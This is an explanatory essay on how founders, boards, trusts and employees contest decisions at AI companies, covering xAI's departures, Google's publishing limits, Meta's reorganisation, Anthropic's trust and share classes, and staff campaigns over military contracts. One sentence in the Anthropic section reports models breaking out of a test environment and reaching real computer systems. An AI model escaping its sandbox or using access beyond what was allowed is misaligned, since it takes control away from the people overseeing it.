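Musk presented the departures as part of a reorganisation that "unfortunately required parting ways with some people". At a staff meeting in February, he said some people suit the early stages of a company better than the later ones. He also told staff that "what matters is velocity and acceleration", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He did not say which co-founders he had asked to leave.

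Money explains some of the timing. Seven of the eleven left within eight weeks of the SpaceX deal, which turned their xAI shares into shares of a company preparing to go public. Entrepreneur's *Half of Elon Musk's xAI Founding Team Has Now Left the Company* called the departures amicable and noted that it was an excellent time to raise money for a new AI company. Wu and Ba spoke warmly of xAI, and Ba thanked Musk. But people who hold shares in their former employer have good reason to be polite, so these farewells are weak evidence that they left happily.

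The Next Web reported that Ba resigned amid tension over demands to improve the performance of xAI's models. Former employees complained that the company only copied its competitors. In March, Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it "from the foundations up" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*). The company had reportedly paused Macrohard, its project to build an AI agent that could do any office job, after Pohlen left within weeks of taking charge of it. Musk was also going back through rejected job applications to find people he should have hired.

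The company kept losing staff after its last co-founder left. Wayt reports in *The SpaceXAI Exodus* that more than 50 researchers and engineers who worked on Grok, xAI's chatbot, left after the SpaceX deal. That count includes layoffs and dismissals as well as resignations, so it doesn't show how many people objected to Musk's decisions. The Information reported in *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* that in November 2026 the company laid off about 60 people who worked on its image and video generator.

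xAI tried to limit the loss of knowledge from departing staff by suing OpenAI over trade secrets that a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, had allegedly stolen. A judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the alleged theft, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI appealed in July.

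### Did Musk's staff ignore safety, or did Musk?

In *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (Field, 2026), two former xAI employees who spoke anonymously to The Verge agree that the company neglected safety but disagree about who was responsible. One said that "safety is a dead org at xAI" and that the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of its models beyond basic filters for material such as child sexual abuse images. He thought this had contributed to Grok's turn towards sexual content, which had disillusioned many of his colleagues. The other said that Musk was actively trying to make the model "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as a form of censorship.

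Musk replied on X that "everyone's job is safety", according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency site. He argued that Tesla and SpaceX make very safe products without large separate safety departments, and that such departments often exist only to reassure outsiders. This is a serious argument, since a safety team that nobody listens to may be worse than engineers who take responsibility for their own work. But the argument holds only if engineers have time to test what they build and can refuse to release it. The second source said that xAI's engineers released changes immediately and that for a long time nobody reviewed them.

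Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, filed a lawsuit in June 2026 whose claims no court has tested. He says that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Jimmy Ba, Kim's supervisor, ignored Musk's directions. Kim says Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on safety to xAI's leaders. xAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). eWeek's *xAI Fired Engineer Who Raised Grok Safety Concerns, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) reports that Kim also alleges Ba tried to avoid EU-required safety testing for a programming model and would rather release a riskier model than one that performed worse.

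If Kim is right, Musk's complete formal authority did not give him real authority over safety tests, because he depended on Ba to carry out his orders and report the results. The presentation might have told Musk what was happening. If The Verge's sources are right, Musk knew and approved. Both accounts could be partly true, since an executive can ask for safety processes in general and still press for a release that leaves no time for them. One source said xAI made many release decisions in a group chat that included Musk and the whole company. Staff could object directly to the owner, but only in front of all their colleagues. The other source advised surviving by "shutting up and doing what Elon wants".

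### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

In their 2017 email, Brockman and Sutskever shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". DeepMind's leaders had a similar worry about Google, which had bought their London laboratory in 2014, and they spent years trying to negotiate more autonomy. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other ideas, an independent legal structure like those nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. Google had not agreed, and Hassabis had told staff the month before that the talks were over.

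DeepMind had little to bargain with. It lost £477 million in 2019, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it that year. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money and computing power on that scale. Its researchers could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, but no company had publicly offered to hire them all. Commenting on the outcome, DeepMind said its partnership with Google had been extremely successful.

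Hassabis stayed, and his influence within Google grew. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put him in charge of the combined lab. That probably gives him far more computing power than an independent DeepMind could have afforded, but Alphabet's management can still overrule or replace him. Whether he made a good bargain depends on how often he and management disagree, which outsiders rarely learn.

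### Timnit Gebru's paper and the limits on publishing

In 2020, Google had a dispute with Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, over a research paper she had written with colleagues and outside academics. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* warned about large language models' energy use, the biases in their training data and readers' tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. Managers told her to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it.

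Gebru asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. She also criticised the company's treatment of women and minority staff in an email to an internal group. On 2 December 2020, Google told her it was accepting her resignation immediately and cited her email to the group. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

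Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored important recent work, including research on making models more efficient and less biased. He also said that internal reviewers needed two weeks but had received the paper a day before its deadline. Colleagues answered that researchers often submitted papers that late without trouble. Dean's criticism of the content may have been fair, but academic reviewers normally deal with missing references by asking for them. The paper appeared at a conference in March 2021.

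Google lost more of the team over the dispute. In February 2021 it dismissed Margaret Mitchell, Gebru's co-leader, saying she had moved confidential files outside the company. Axios had reported that she was searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Samy Bengio, a senior research manager who had supported Gebru, resigned in April. As with OpenAI's dismissals in 2026, the company cited conduct and procedure, while the researchers believed it objected to their work.

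Google later restricted publication more widely, for commercial reasons. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025, citing current and former researchers, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month delay for "strategic" papers on generative AI and required researchers to persuade several colleagues before publishing. One researcher said he could not imagine the company now releasing something like its 2017 paper on the transformer, the design that underlies today's language models and that competitors had used to overtake Google.

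Some of the researchers' examples are more worrying than a delay. They told the newspaper that the company had blocked one paper that compared its Gemini model unfavourably with a competitor's, and another about a weakness in ChatGPT. A person close to Google DeepMind denied it blocked papers on security weaknesses and said it published them under a policy of responsible disclosure. The person also said the new rules spared researchers from spending months on work they would never be allowed to publish. Google DeepMind still publishes hundreds of papers a year, but its management now has more say over which findings outsiders can check.

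A researcher who dislikes these rules can leave, but may have to wait before joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's staff in Britain had contracts that barred them from working for a competitor for up to a year, while Google kept paying them. Google said it used such terms selectively. AI research moves so quickly that, after a year away, much of what a researcher knows may no longer be useful to a competitor.

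### Meta's closed research group

Within a few months in 2025, Meta went from encouraging open research to building a closed group inside the company. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, had founded its research laboratory, FAIR, in 2013, and the laboratory published nearly all its work. Llama 4, the language model Meta released in April 2025, disappointed many users. Mark Zuckerberg responded by investing $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hiring its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to run a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

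In August Wang divided the organisation into four parts. TBD Lab, a small group of expensive new recruits, would train the most capable models. The other three were FAIR, a product group and an infrastructure group. The *New York Times* reported that TBD Lab worked in a separate space beside Zuckerberg's office. In October Meta cut about 600 jobs from the other three groups and none from TBD Lab. Wang told staff that smaller teams would need fewer conversations to reach a decision.

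The separation made it clear whose work mattered most, but senior people still argued. According to the *New York Times*, two long-serving executives, Chris Cox and Andrew Bosworth, wanted the new model to improve Meta's social networks and advertising, while Wang wanted to first catch up with OpenAI and Google. Meta said its leaders agreed on their goals. Disputes like this are easier to settle at Meta than at OpenAI because both sides know Zuckerberg will decide and no director can overrule him for long.

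LeCun disagreed with Meta about the science. He thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence because they learn mostly from text, and he wanted to build "world models", which use video and other data to learn how the physical world behaves. Meta was spending most of its money on the approach he considered a dead end. He also had to report to Wang, who was decades younger and had never been a researcher. The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added another review before FAIR could publish its work, and that LeCun had talked about resigning.

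LeCun announced his departure from Meta in November 2025 and founded a company to develop world models. In a January 2026 interview with the *Financial Times*, he called Wang inexperienced in research and said that Meta's staff had "fudged" Llama 4's test results a little by using different versions of the model for different tests. He also said that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved. LeCun's accusation about the tests was different from the one Meta had denied in April 2025, which was that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions.

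Meta's decision is easy to defend on business grounds, because the company was behind its competitors in language models, which people were already paying for, while world models remained a long-term bet. Wang had told staff that TBD Lab would use FAIR's ideas in its larger training runs, so he saw some value in the older laboratory. When LeCun left, he thanked Zuckerberg and said that Meta would be a partner of his new company. Both men may be better off apart, since LeCun can now pursue his own ideas with other investors' money and Zuckerberg no longer employs a famous scientist who publicly doubts his strategy.

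### Thinking Machines Lab and Qwen

A founder can also have this much control at a young company. Mira Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab after leaving OpenAI, and The Information reported in 2025 that she could outvote all its other directors combined. On 14 January 2026 she announced that the company had parted ways with its chief technology officer and co-founder, Barret Zoph. Within about an hour, OpenAI said it had rehired Zoph and two of his colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. OpenAI's Fidji Simo told staff that, two days before Murati fired him, Zoph had said he was thinking of leaving. Anonymous accounts in the press gave conflicting reasons, so it isn't clear whether the dispute was about the company's direction. Murati could settle the matter at once because she controlled the board vote, but she could not stop three of her most senior people from joining a competitor the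 same day.

At the Chinese company Alibaba, Lin Junyang, the technical leader of the Qwen models, announced in March 2026 that he was stepping down. Press reports relying on anonymous sources linked his decision to a reorganisation that would have divided his team's work among several groups. Lin gave no detailed public explanation. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, accepted the resignation, said that the company would continue to release open models, and joined a new group to coordinate their development.

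### Why these departures changed so little

Concentrated control has prevented fights at xAI, Google and Meta over who may dismiss the chief executive, like the one between OpenAI's board and staff in 2023, because it was obvious who had that power. Researchers still disagreed with the people in charge about safety, publishing and which ideas to pursue, but they usually lost, and many of them left.

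People also leave AI companies for health reasons, better offers and the chance to start a business, among other reasons. OpenAI, which had no single owner, lost a large part of its long-term safety staff in 2024. High turnover is therefore poor evidence that concentrated control makes people leave. It is more telling that none of the departures described here is known to have reversed the decision behind it. Google did not reinstate Gebru, Meta did not return to LeCun's research programme, and Musk kept control of xAI after all his co-founders had left.

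OpenAI's employees got their way in 2023 by threatening to leave all at once, whereas xAI's co-founders left one or a few at a time over almost two years. Musk could use SpaceX's money to replace them, though at considerable cost. Brockman and Sutskever had warned him in 2017 that the power to leave would not be enough to restrain someone who controlled the company. What happened at xAI supports their warning, although the company's need to rebuild suggests that its founders were more valuable than their lack of influence implied.

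An owner may also learn less with each departure. Kim says he lost his job before he could present his safety findings, and FAIR's critics of language models now work elsewhere. The staff who remain are more likely to agree with the owner or to think it safer not to argue, so the owner has fewer ways to find out that a decision was wrong before customers, regulators or competitors do.

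## Does Anthropic's structure prevent these conflicts?

Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, whose direction they could not change. Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, announced his departure in December 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and five other former OpenAI employees. The founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose most of the company's directors, and before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 they gave themselves a majority of the general shareholder vote. Anthropic has had no public fight over who leads it, but the trust has never publicly used its power against the founders.

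### Why the founders left OpenAI

Amodei has said that while building OpenAI's early language models, he and his colleagues came to believe that more computing power would keep making models more capable, and that this had to come with work on safety. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2024, he denied that they had left because of Microsoft's investment or because OpenAI had started selling products. He said they disagreed over how to go about it, and that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that safety work could not succeed at a company whose leaders were not sincere.

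OpenAI gave a friendlier account at the time. Altman said that Amodei had always shared OpenAI's goals and that his new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI for the same customers.

Sutskever described a struggle over jobs as well as ideas. According to his 2023 memo about Altman, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman dismissed. Sutskever said in his deposition that he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. He took much of the memo from colleagues, so it is weak evidence of what Amodei demanded. But a struggle over jobs is compatible with one over ideas, since someone who doubts that a company's leaders will handle a dangerous technology well has an obvious reason to want their jobs.

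### How the trust and the share classes work

The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, although the founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals" in an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

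The trust had four trustees in October 2026, according to Lichtenberg. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity, is the chair. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the trustees had served less than five months. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its first trustees included Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

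The trust's power comes from a single special share. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by lawyers who worked on the trust's design, says the share at first let the trust elect one of five directors. That number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain milestones. The board now has seven seats, and the trust can appoint or remove the directors in four of them.

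The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August 2026 that the founders were to receive extra votes for the first time, to help protect them from outside shareholders. In September, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Anthropic's filing of 26 October describes five classes of share.

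| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with at most 49.9% of the vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote, including the election of three directors |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote |
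| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors |

The founders' vote does not depend on their wealth. Lichtenberg calculates that each could give away 98% of their shares and keep a say over the Class F share. Issuing more shares to the public does not dilute the vote. It disappears only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds the Class F share.

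The founders can use this majority only if most of them agree. Otherwise, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which lets Class A shareholders decide. For example, if 60% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 60% of the Class F share's 50.1% also goes in favour, and the proposal passes with 60% of the total.

Dario Amodei might have more influence in such a split than the other founders. Two agreements permanently give the chief executive the votes of shares belonging to two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

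### What if the trust's directors oppose the chief executive?

Suppose Amodei wants to release a model and the four directors chosen by the trust think it is too dangerous. The trustees can't stop him themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies them authority over daily management and strategy. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, executives normally decide whether to release a model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus for executives to defer to the board.

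The board could still overrule or dismiss Amodei, but the result would depend on how many of the trust's directors were in office and whether they agreed.

| Directors against Amodei | Directors for him | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | The board stops the release, and could dismiss him |
| 3 | 4 | He prevails |
| 3 | 3, with one seat vacant | On a release, he breaks the tie; a motion to dismiss him fails for lack of a majority |

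The last row relies on the charter that applied before the share sale. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that this charter let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. According to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026), some board decisions also needed more than a simple majority, so four votes would not be enough for those decisions.

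Anthropic announced that directors chosen by the trust first became a majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. In May another of the trust's directors, Jay Kreps, resigned, probably because of a conflict of interest. The trust had not filled his seat by 7 October, according to loops.

For more than four months, the trust's directors could not outvote the others, even though the trust had the legal right to a majority. A suitable director may be hard to find, since many qualified people have ties to a competitor. But the trust lacked a majority during an unusually important summer, when Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and gained access to real computer systems, and when it planned new voting power for its founders.

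With all four seats filled, the trust's directors could dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive. They probably could not remove him from the board, because the founders' share controls the election of the other three directors. He could therefore remain a director after his dismissal, on a board chaired by his sister, Daniela Amodei. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, removed Altman from their board on the day they dismissed him.

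### Who can change the trust?

The charter that loops examined allowed the trust's special share to become an ordinary one only with the trust's consent. But when Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the arrangement without the trustees' agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early critique, objected that Anthropic had not published the details or shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic has since filed the trust agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus.

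Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School regard the shareholders' power to end the trust as a strength. Their example of what can go wrong without such a power is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company that Unilever bought in 2000. Unilever agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission, and it could not easily remove them. In 2021 they refused to renew the licence of the company that sold Ben & Jerry's in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, and several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in Unilever. Unilever then gave the Israeli company permanent rights, against the directors' wishes, and later spun off its ice cream business.

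Fried told Gioino that trustees who know investors can remove them will "back off" before a dispute leads to their removal. This restraint may protect investors, and perhaps the trust itself, from a ruinous fight. It is less reassuring to someone who wants the trust to stop a profitable but dangerous release, because investors would be most likely to object in that case.

Fried and Reiter described the terms that applied before the share sale. If Anthropic's founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, as Mowshowitz concluded, they have taken over much of the veto that Wall Street investors held.

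Employees could therefore decide a conflict between the trust and the founders. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign before the board would take Altman back. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could instead ask employees to vote with them to change the trust. Employees would risk much less by voting than by resigning, and the directors would find it harder to resist a legal vote than a letter threatening resignations.

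Rijo found that Anthropic employees lose their Class E shares if they join a rival. So someone who left over a disagreement and started a competing company, as Anthropic's founders did in 2021, would have no say.

### How staff can object

The Responsible Scaling Policy gives staff ways to raise concerns besides written feedback on Risk Reports. The October 2024 version promised a way to report suspected breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection against retaliation, and a route to directors for complaints about the officer. The route to directors is important because Anthropic gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders.

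The same version promised that non-disparagement agreements would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, another founder, acknowledged that some of Anthropic's own severance agreements had included non-disparagement terms and said that people who had signed them were free to speak about safety.

These channels are most useful to an employee who thinks a colleague has broken the policy, because one who thinks the policy is too weak can complain but has no breach to report. This limit became more important in February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy.

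Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it recommended for the whole industry, and dropped the general promise to stop alone. Kaplan told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors continued. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who had pushed for the revision, also publicly defended the new version.

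Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told *Time* that the change was evidence that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also feared that, without fixed thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm. Anthropic's reasoning is coherent if a pause would give the lead to a less careful company. But the change also means that staff can no longer cite a written promise when they argue that Anthropic should stop regardless of what competitors do.

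The board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. In February, the trust had not yet chosen a majority of the directors, and no trustee is known to have objected. The trustees may have agreed with Kaplan, or privately opposed the change and lost.

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned two weeks before the new policy appeared. He wrote in his letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, including inside the organisation. He didn't identify a particular decision, so the letter can't be counted as an objection to the new policy.

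### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon made a much broader accusation when he announced on X on 8 September 2026 that he was resigning as a researcher at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

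According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), Coxon said he had spent three years doing research at the two companies, but only four months of that was at Anthropic. He therefore knew more about the race between the companies than a typical newcomer, but had seen little of how Anthropic makes decisions over time. He gave up his Anthropic equity when he left.

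At least two current Anthropic employees publicly supported Coxon's warning. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger called him "correct" and wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believed their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. Both confirmed Coxon's account of what people in the industry believe, but neither said that Anthropic should stop.

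Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions about Coxon. It had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension", Fortune reported. That doesn't address Coxon's objection, which was to the race itself, because a company can be more careful than its competitors and still be racing them.

The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify to the New York City Council on 5 October. The council's speaker, Julie Menin, had urged AI whistleblowers to appear as the city considered new safeguards. Anthropic was to send Logan Graham, who leads the team that tests its models for dangerous capabilities.

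Coxon is a whistleblower only in a loose sense. He objected to a course that Anthropic pursues openly, and the company warns of existential risks in its own prospectus. In his reported posts, he did not accuse Anthropic of concealing a test result or misleading its directors. Toner, by contrast, complained that OpenAI's board lacked accurate information, which better reporting to the board could have fixed. Anthropic's board and trust could know everything Coxon knew and still decide to continue.

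### Why has there been no public rupture?

All seven of Anthropic's founders were still there in October 2026, when they became the first members of the company that holds their Class F share. xAI, by contrast, has lost all of Musk's co-founders. Anthropic's founders had already left one company together, so they had good reason to trust each other and knew roughly what they wanted to build. Anthropic's public fight with the US Department of Defense in 2026 was with a customer, not among its leaders.

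Anthropic's rising value may also have helped, because it gives people a reason to settle their arguments quietly, particularly before they can easily sell their shares. Staff could not easily sell theirs until November, so it is too early to know whether more of them will leave.

Founder control does less to prevent these conflicts at Anthropic than at Meta or xAI, because Anthropic's founders can't choose most of the directors. A serious disagreement could produce two groups that each have a legal claim to prevail. Shared beliefs have probably prevented such a disagreement.

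There is no public record of the trust's directors blocking anything, and they had a majority for little more than a month before Kreps resigned. The trust may still have had some influence that outsiders can't see, because executives who know that it chooses most of the board may drop proposals it would dislike. Fried told Gioino that other companies might copy the structure if it worked at Anthropic for 10 or 15 years.

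By then some of the founders may have left. Their share disappears once fewer than three remain, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The trustees would then supervise executives who may not hold the founders' beliefs or trust one another as the founders do.

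## When have staff campaigns changed a company's decision?

If Anthropic's trust and founders come into conflict, employees may be able to vote on the result. At other companies, staff who dislike a decision have to leave or object. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Employees who leave get away from the problem, but the company may not learn what it did wrong. Those who object can explain their complaint in anything from a word with a manager to a public petition, but the company can ignore it.

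Hirschman argued that a credible threat to leave makes voice stronger, because a company has more reason to listen to people it could lose. But leaving can weaken voice if the people who care most go first and nobody remains to argue.

Political scientists later turned his idea into a simple game. Suppose a contract is worth 10 points to a company, and some employees want the company to turn it down. The company gives way only if the employees would really leave and keeping them is worth more than 10 points. It would rather lose a hundred engineers worth 0.05 points each than give up the contract, because together they are worth only 5. One scientist worth 15 points could stop the contract, unless the company thinks the scientist is bluffing. Google's staff have tried both kinds of pressure over military work.

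### Project Maven

In 2018 Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI under a contract called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against it, and Google did not renew the contract, according to The Next Web's *In 2018, 4,000 Google employees killed a Pentagon contract*. The signatories were roughly 5% of the 85,000 or so people Google's parent company employed at the time. Several employees also resigned (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

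Google then published AI principles that ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people, and surveillance that violated international norms. The principles led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract that year, according to *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). Alex Turner was a researcher at Google DeepMind who later campaigned against its military work.

Apart from the November 2023 letter that helped bring Altman back to OpenAI, Maven is the clearest case of staff at one of these companies reversing a major decision. Google's pledge lasted nearly seven years. The company removed it in February 2025, and Demis Hassabis co-wrote the announcement, which cited "a global competition taking place for AI leadership", according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

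One effect of the protest outlasted the pledge. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven.

### Letters at DeepMind and OpenAI

DeepMind's staff had their own reason to object because, by Turner's account, Google explicitly promised when it bought the company that DeepMind's AI would never be used for military purposes. In May 2024 about 200 employees, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts, according to GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind*. They wrote that their concerns were not "about the geopolitics of any particular conflict", according to The Verge Today's *Google DeepMind staff call for end to military contracts*. Google kept its contracts and dropped the weapons pledge nine months later.

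The largest letters came during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, and later did.

Staff at Google and OpenAI responded with an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking both companies to refuse the same two uses. By Friday 27 February, 176 people at Google and 47 at OpenAI had signed, according to Lee (2026). A day later the totals were 573 and 93, according to Mr Branding's *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026). TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* eventually reported nearly a thousand signatures.

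OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed. Altman had said that week that OpenAI would also keep its models out of autonomous weapons, but he was already negotiating with the Pentagon, according to an article in *The Atlantic* that Hvylya summarised. OpenAI said its agreement protected the limits Anthropic had wanted, but some analysts found wide loopholes in it. Even if OpenAI is right, the letter can't be given much of the credit, because OpenAI was already negotiating while people were still signing it.

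At Google, Turner tried to work through Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models. He guessed that Google would not care if 100 research engineers resigned but could not easily do without Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 never to support lethal autonomous weapons. More than 100 AI staff wrote to Dean asking for the same limits as Anthropic's, The Decoder reported. Turner, who organised the letter, put the final number at about 250. On 9 March Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. *The New York Times* reported that Google employees' part in the brief added to some officials' doubts about the company, so their involvement may have delayed a deal.

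Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for contract limits and a review body to advise on military deals. Under the proposal, Google could overrule the body but would have to disclose this to its AI staff in a yearly report. Hassabis sent the proposal to two senior policy employees. By Turner's account, they never evaluated it.

In late April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, sent a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) reported the letter on 27 April. The same day, the press reported that Google had signed an agreement letting the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose".

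The table compares the campaigns. The shares for 2026 assume about 187,000 employees at Google and 4,500 at OpenAI.

| Campaign | Demand | Signatories | Share of staff | Company's response | Lasting result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | End a drone-footage contract | About 4,000 | About 5% | Google let the contract lapse and published limits | The limits lasted until 2025 |
| DeepMind letter, 2024 | End military contracts | About 200 | About 5% of DeepMind | Google kept the contracts | None known |
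| Letter to Dean, 2026 | Adopt Anthropic's limits | About 250 | Unknown | Dean backed Anthropic in court | Possibly some delay |
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 2026 | Refuse surveillance and autonomous killing | 573 at Google and 93 at OpenAI on 28 February | 0.3% and 2% | Both companies signed agreements | OpenAI says it kept the limits; critics disagree |
| Letter to Pichai, 2026 | Refuse classified work | More than 600 | 0.3% | Google signed | None known |
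| DeepMind union, from 2025 | Union recognition and an end to military use | 98% of one union's members at DeepMind backed the bid | Unknown | Google refused voluntary recognition | Ballot expected |

The percentages at Google are small partly because the company is so large. Many of the 600 were AI researchers, who are much harder to replace than the average employee.

### Objecting to a contract nobody can read

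Turner learned of the agreement from a group chat at 11:45 p.m. He says Google never announced it internally, and that senior managers had spent March assuring him the company's leaders would not sign such a deal. Employees who planned to resign if Google signed therefore had no clear moment to threaten to do so. Some may also have kept quiet because they believed the assurances.

Staff know even less about what happens after a company signs a contract. The Pentagon has no reason to tell Google that it used Gemini to choose a target, and on a classified network Google's engineers can't check for themselves. Turner notes that even Anthropic's chief executive doesn't know what part, if any, Claude played in the bombing of an Iranian girls' school. Without this information, an objector can only describe what a customer might do, and a manager can dismiss that as speculation.

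Maven was easier to oppose because it had a specific purpose that employees could describe in a sentence. Gemini is a general-purpose model, so an engineer who makes it better at writing software may also be improving it for the military. An employee who objects to military work can't avoid it just by declining one project. According to Nolan, the campaign at DeepMind has included plans for research strikes, in which staff would stop working on Gemini itself.

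Sofia Liguori joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids, and only later learned that Google had a contract to supply AI tools to Israel's military. She used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google's Pentagon agreement became public, and resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). The BBC spoke to several others who had resigned or were unhappy about the military work, according to *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026). Google has not withdrawn from the Pentagon agreement.

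### Individual objections at OpenAI

OpenAI's staff objected to commercial plans as well as military ones. Early in 2026 a researcher resigned after two years because of "deep reservations" about advertising in ChatGPT, and explained her decision in the *New York Times*. She thought the advertising could be used to manipulate users. People tell the chatbot a great deal about themselves, and a company that earns money from advertisers has a reason to exploit that information.

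The same week, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague. She called this "absolutely false", according to KFGO, an American radio station. Neither the order of events nor the two sides' public statements are enough to establish why OpenAI dismissed her. Whatever the reason, her colleagues might have concluded that opposing a product was risky.

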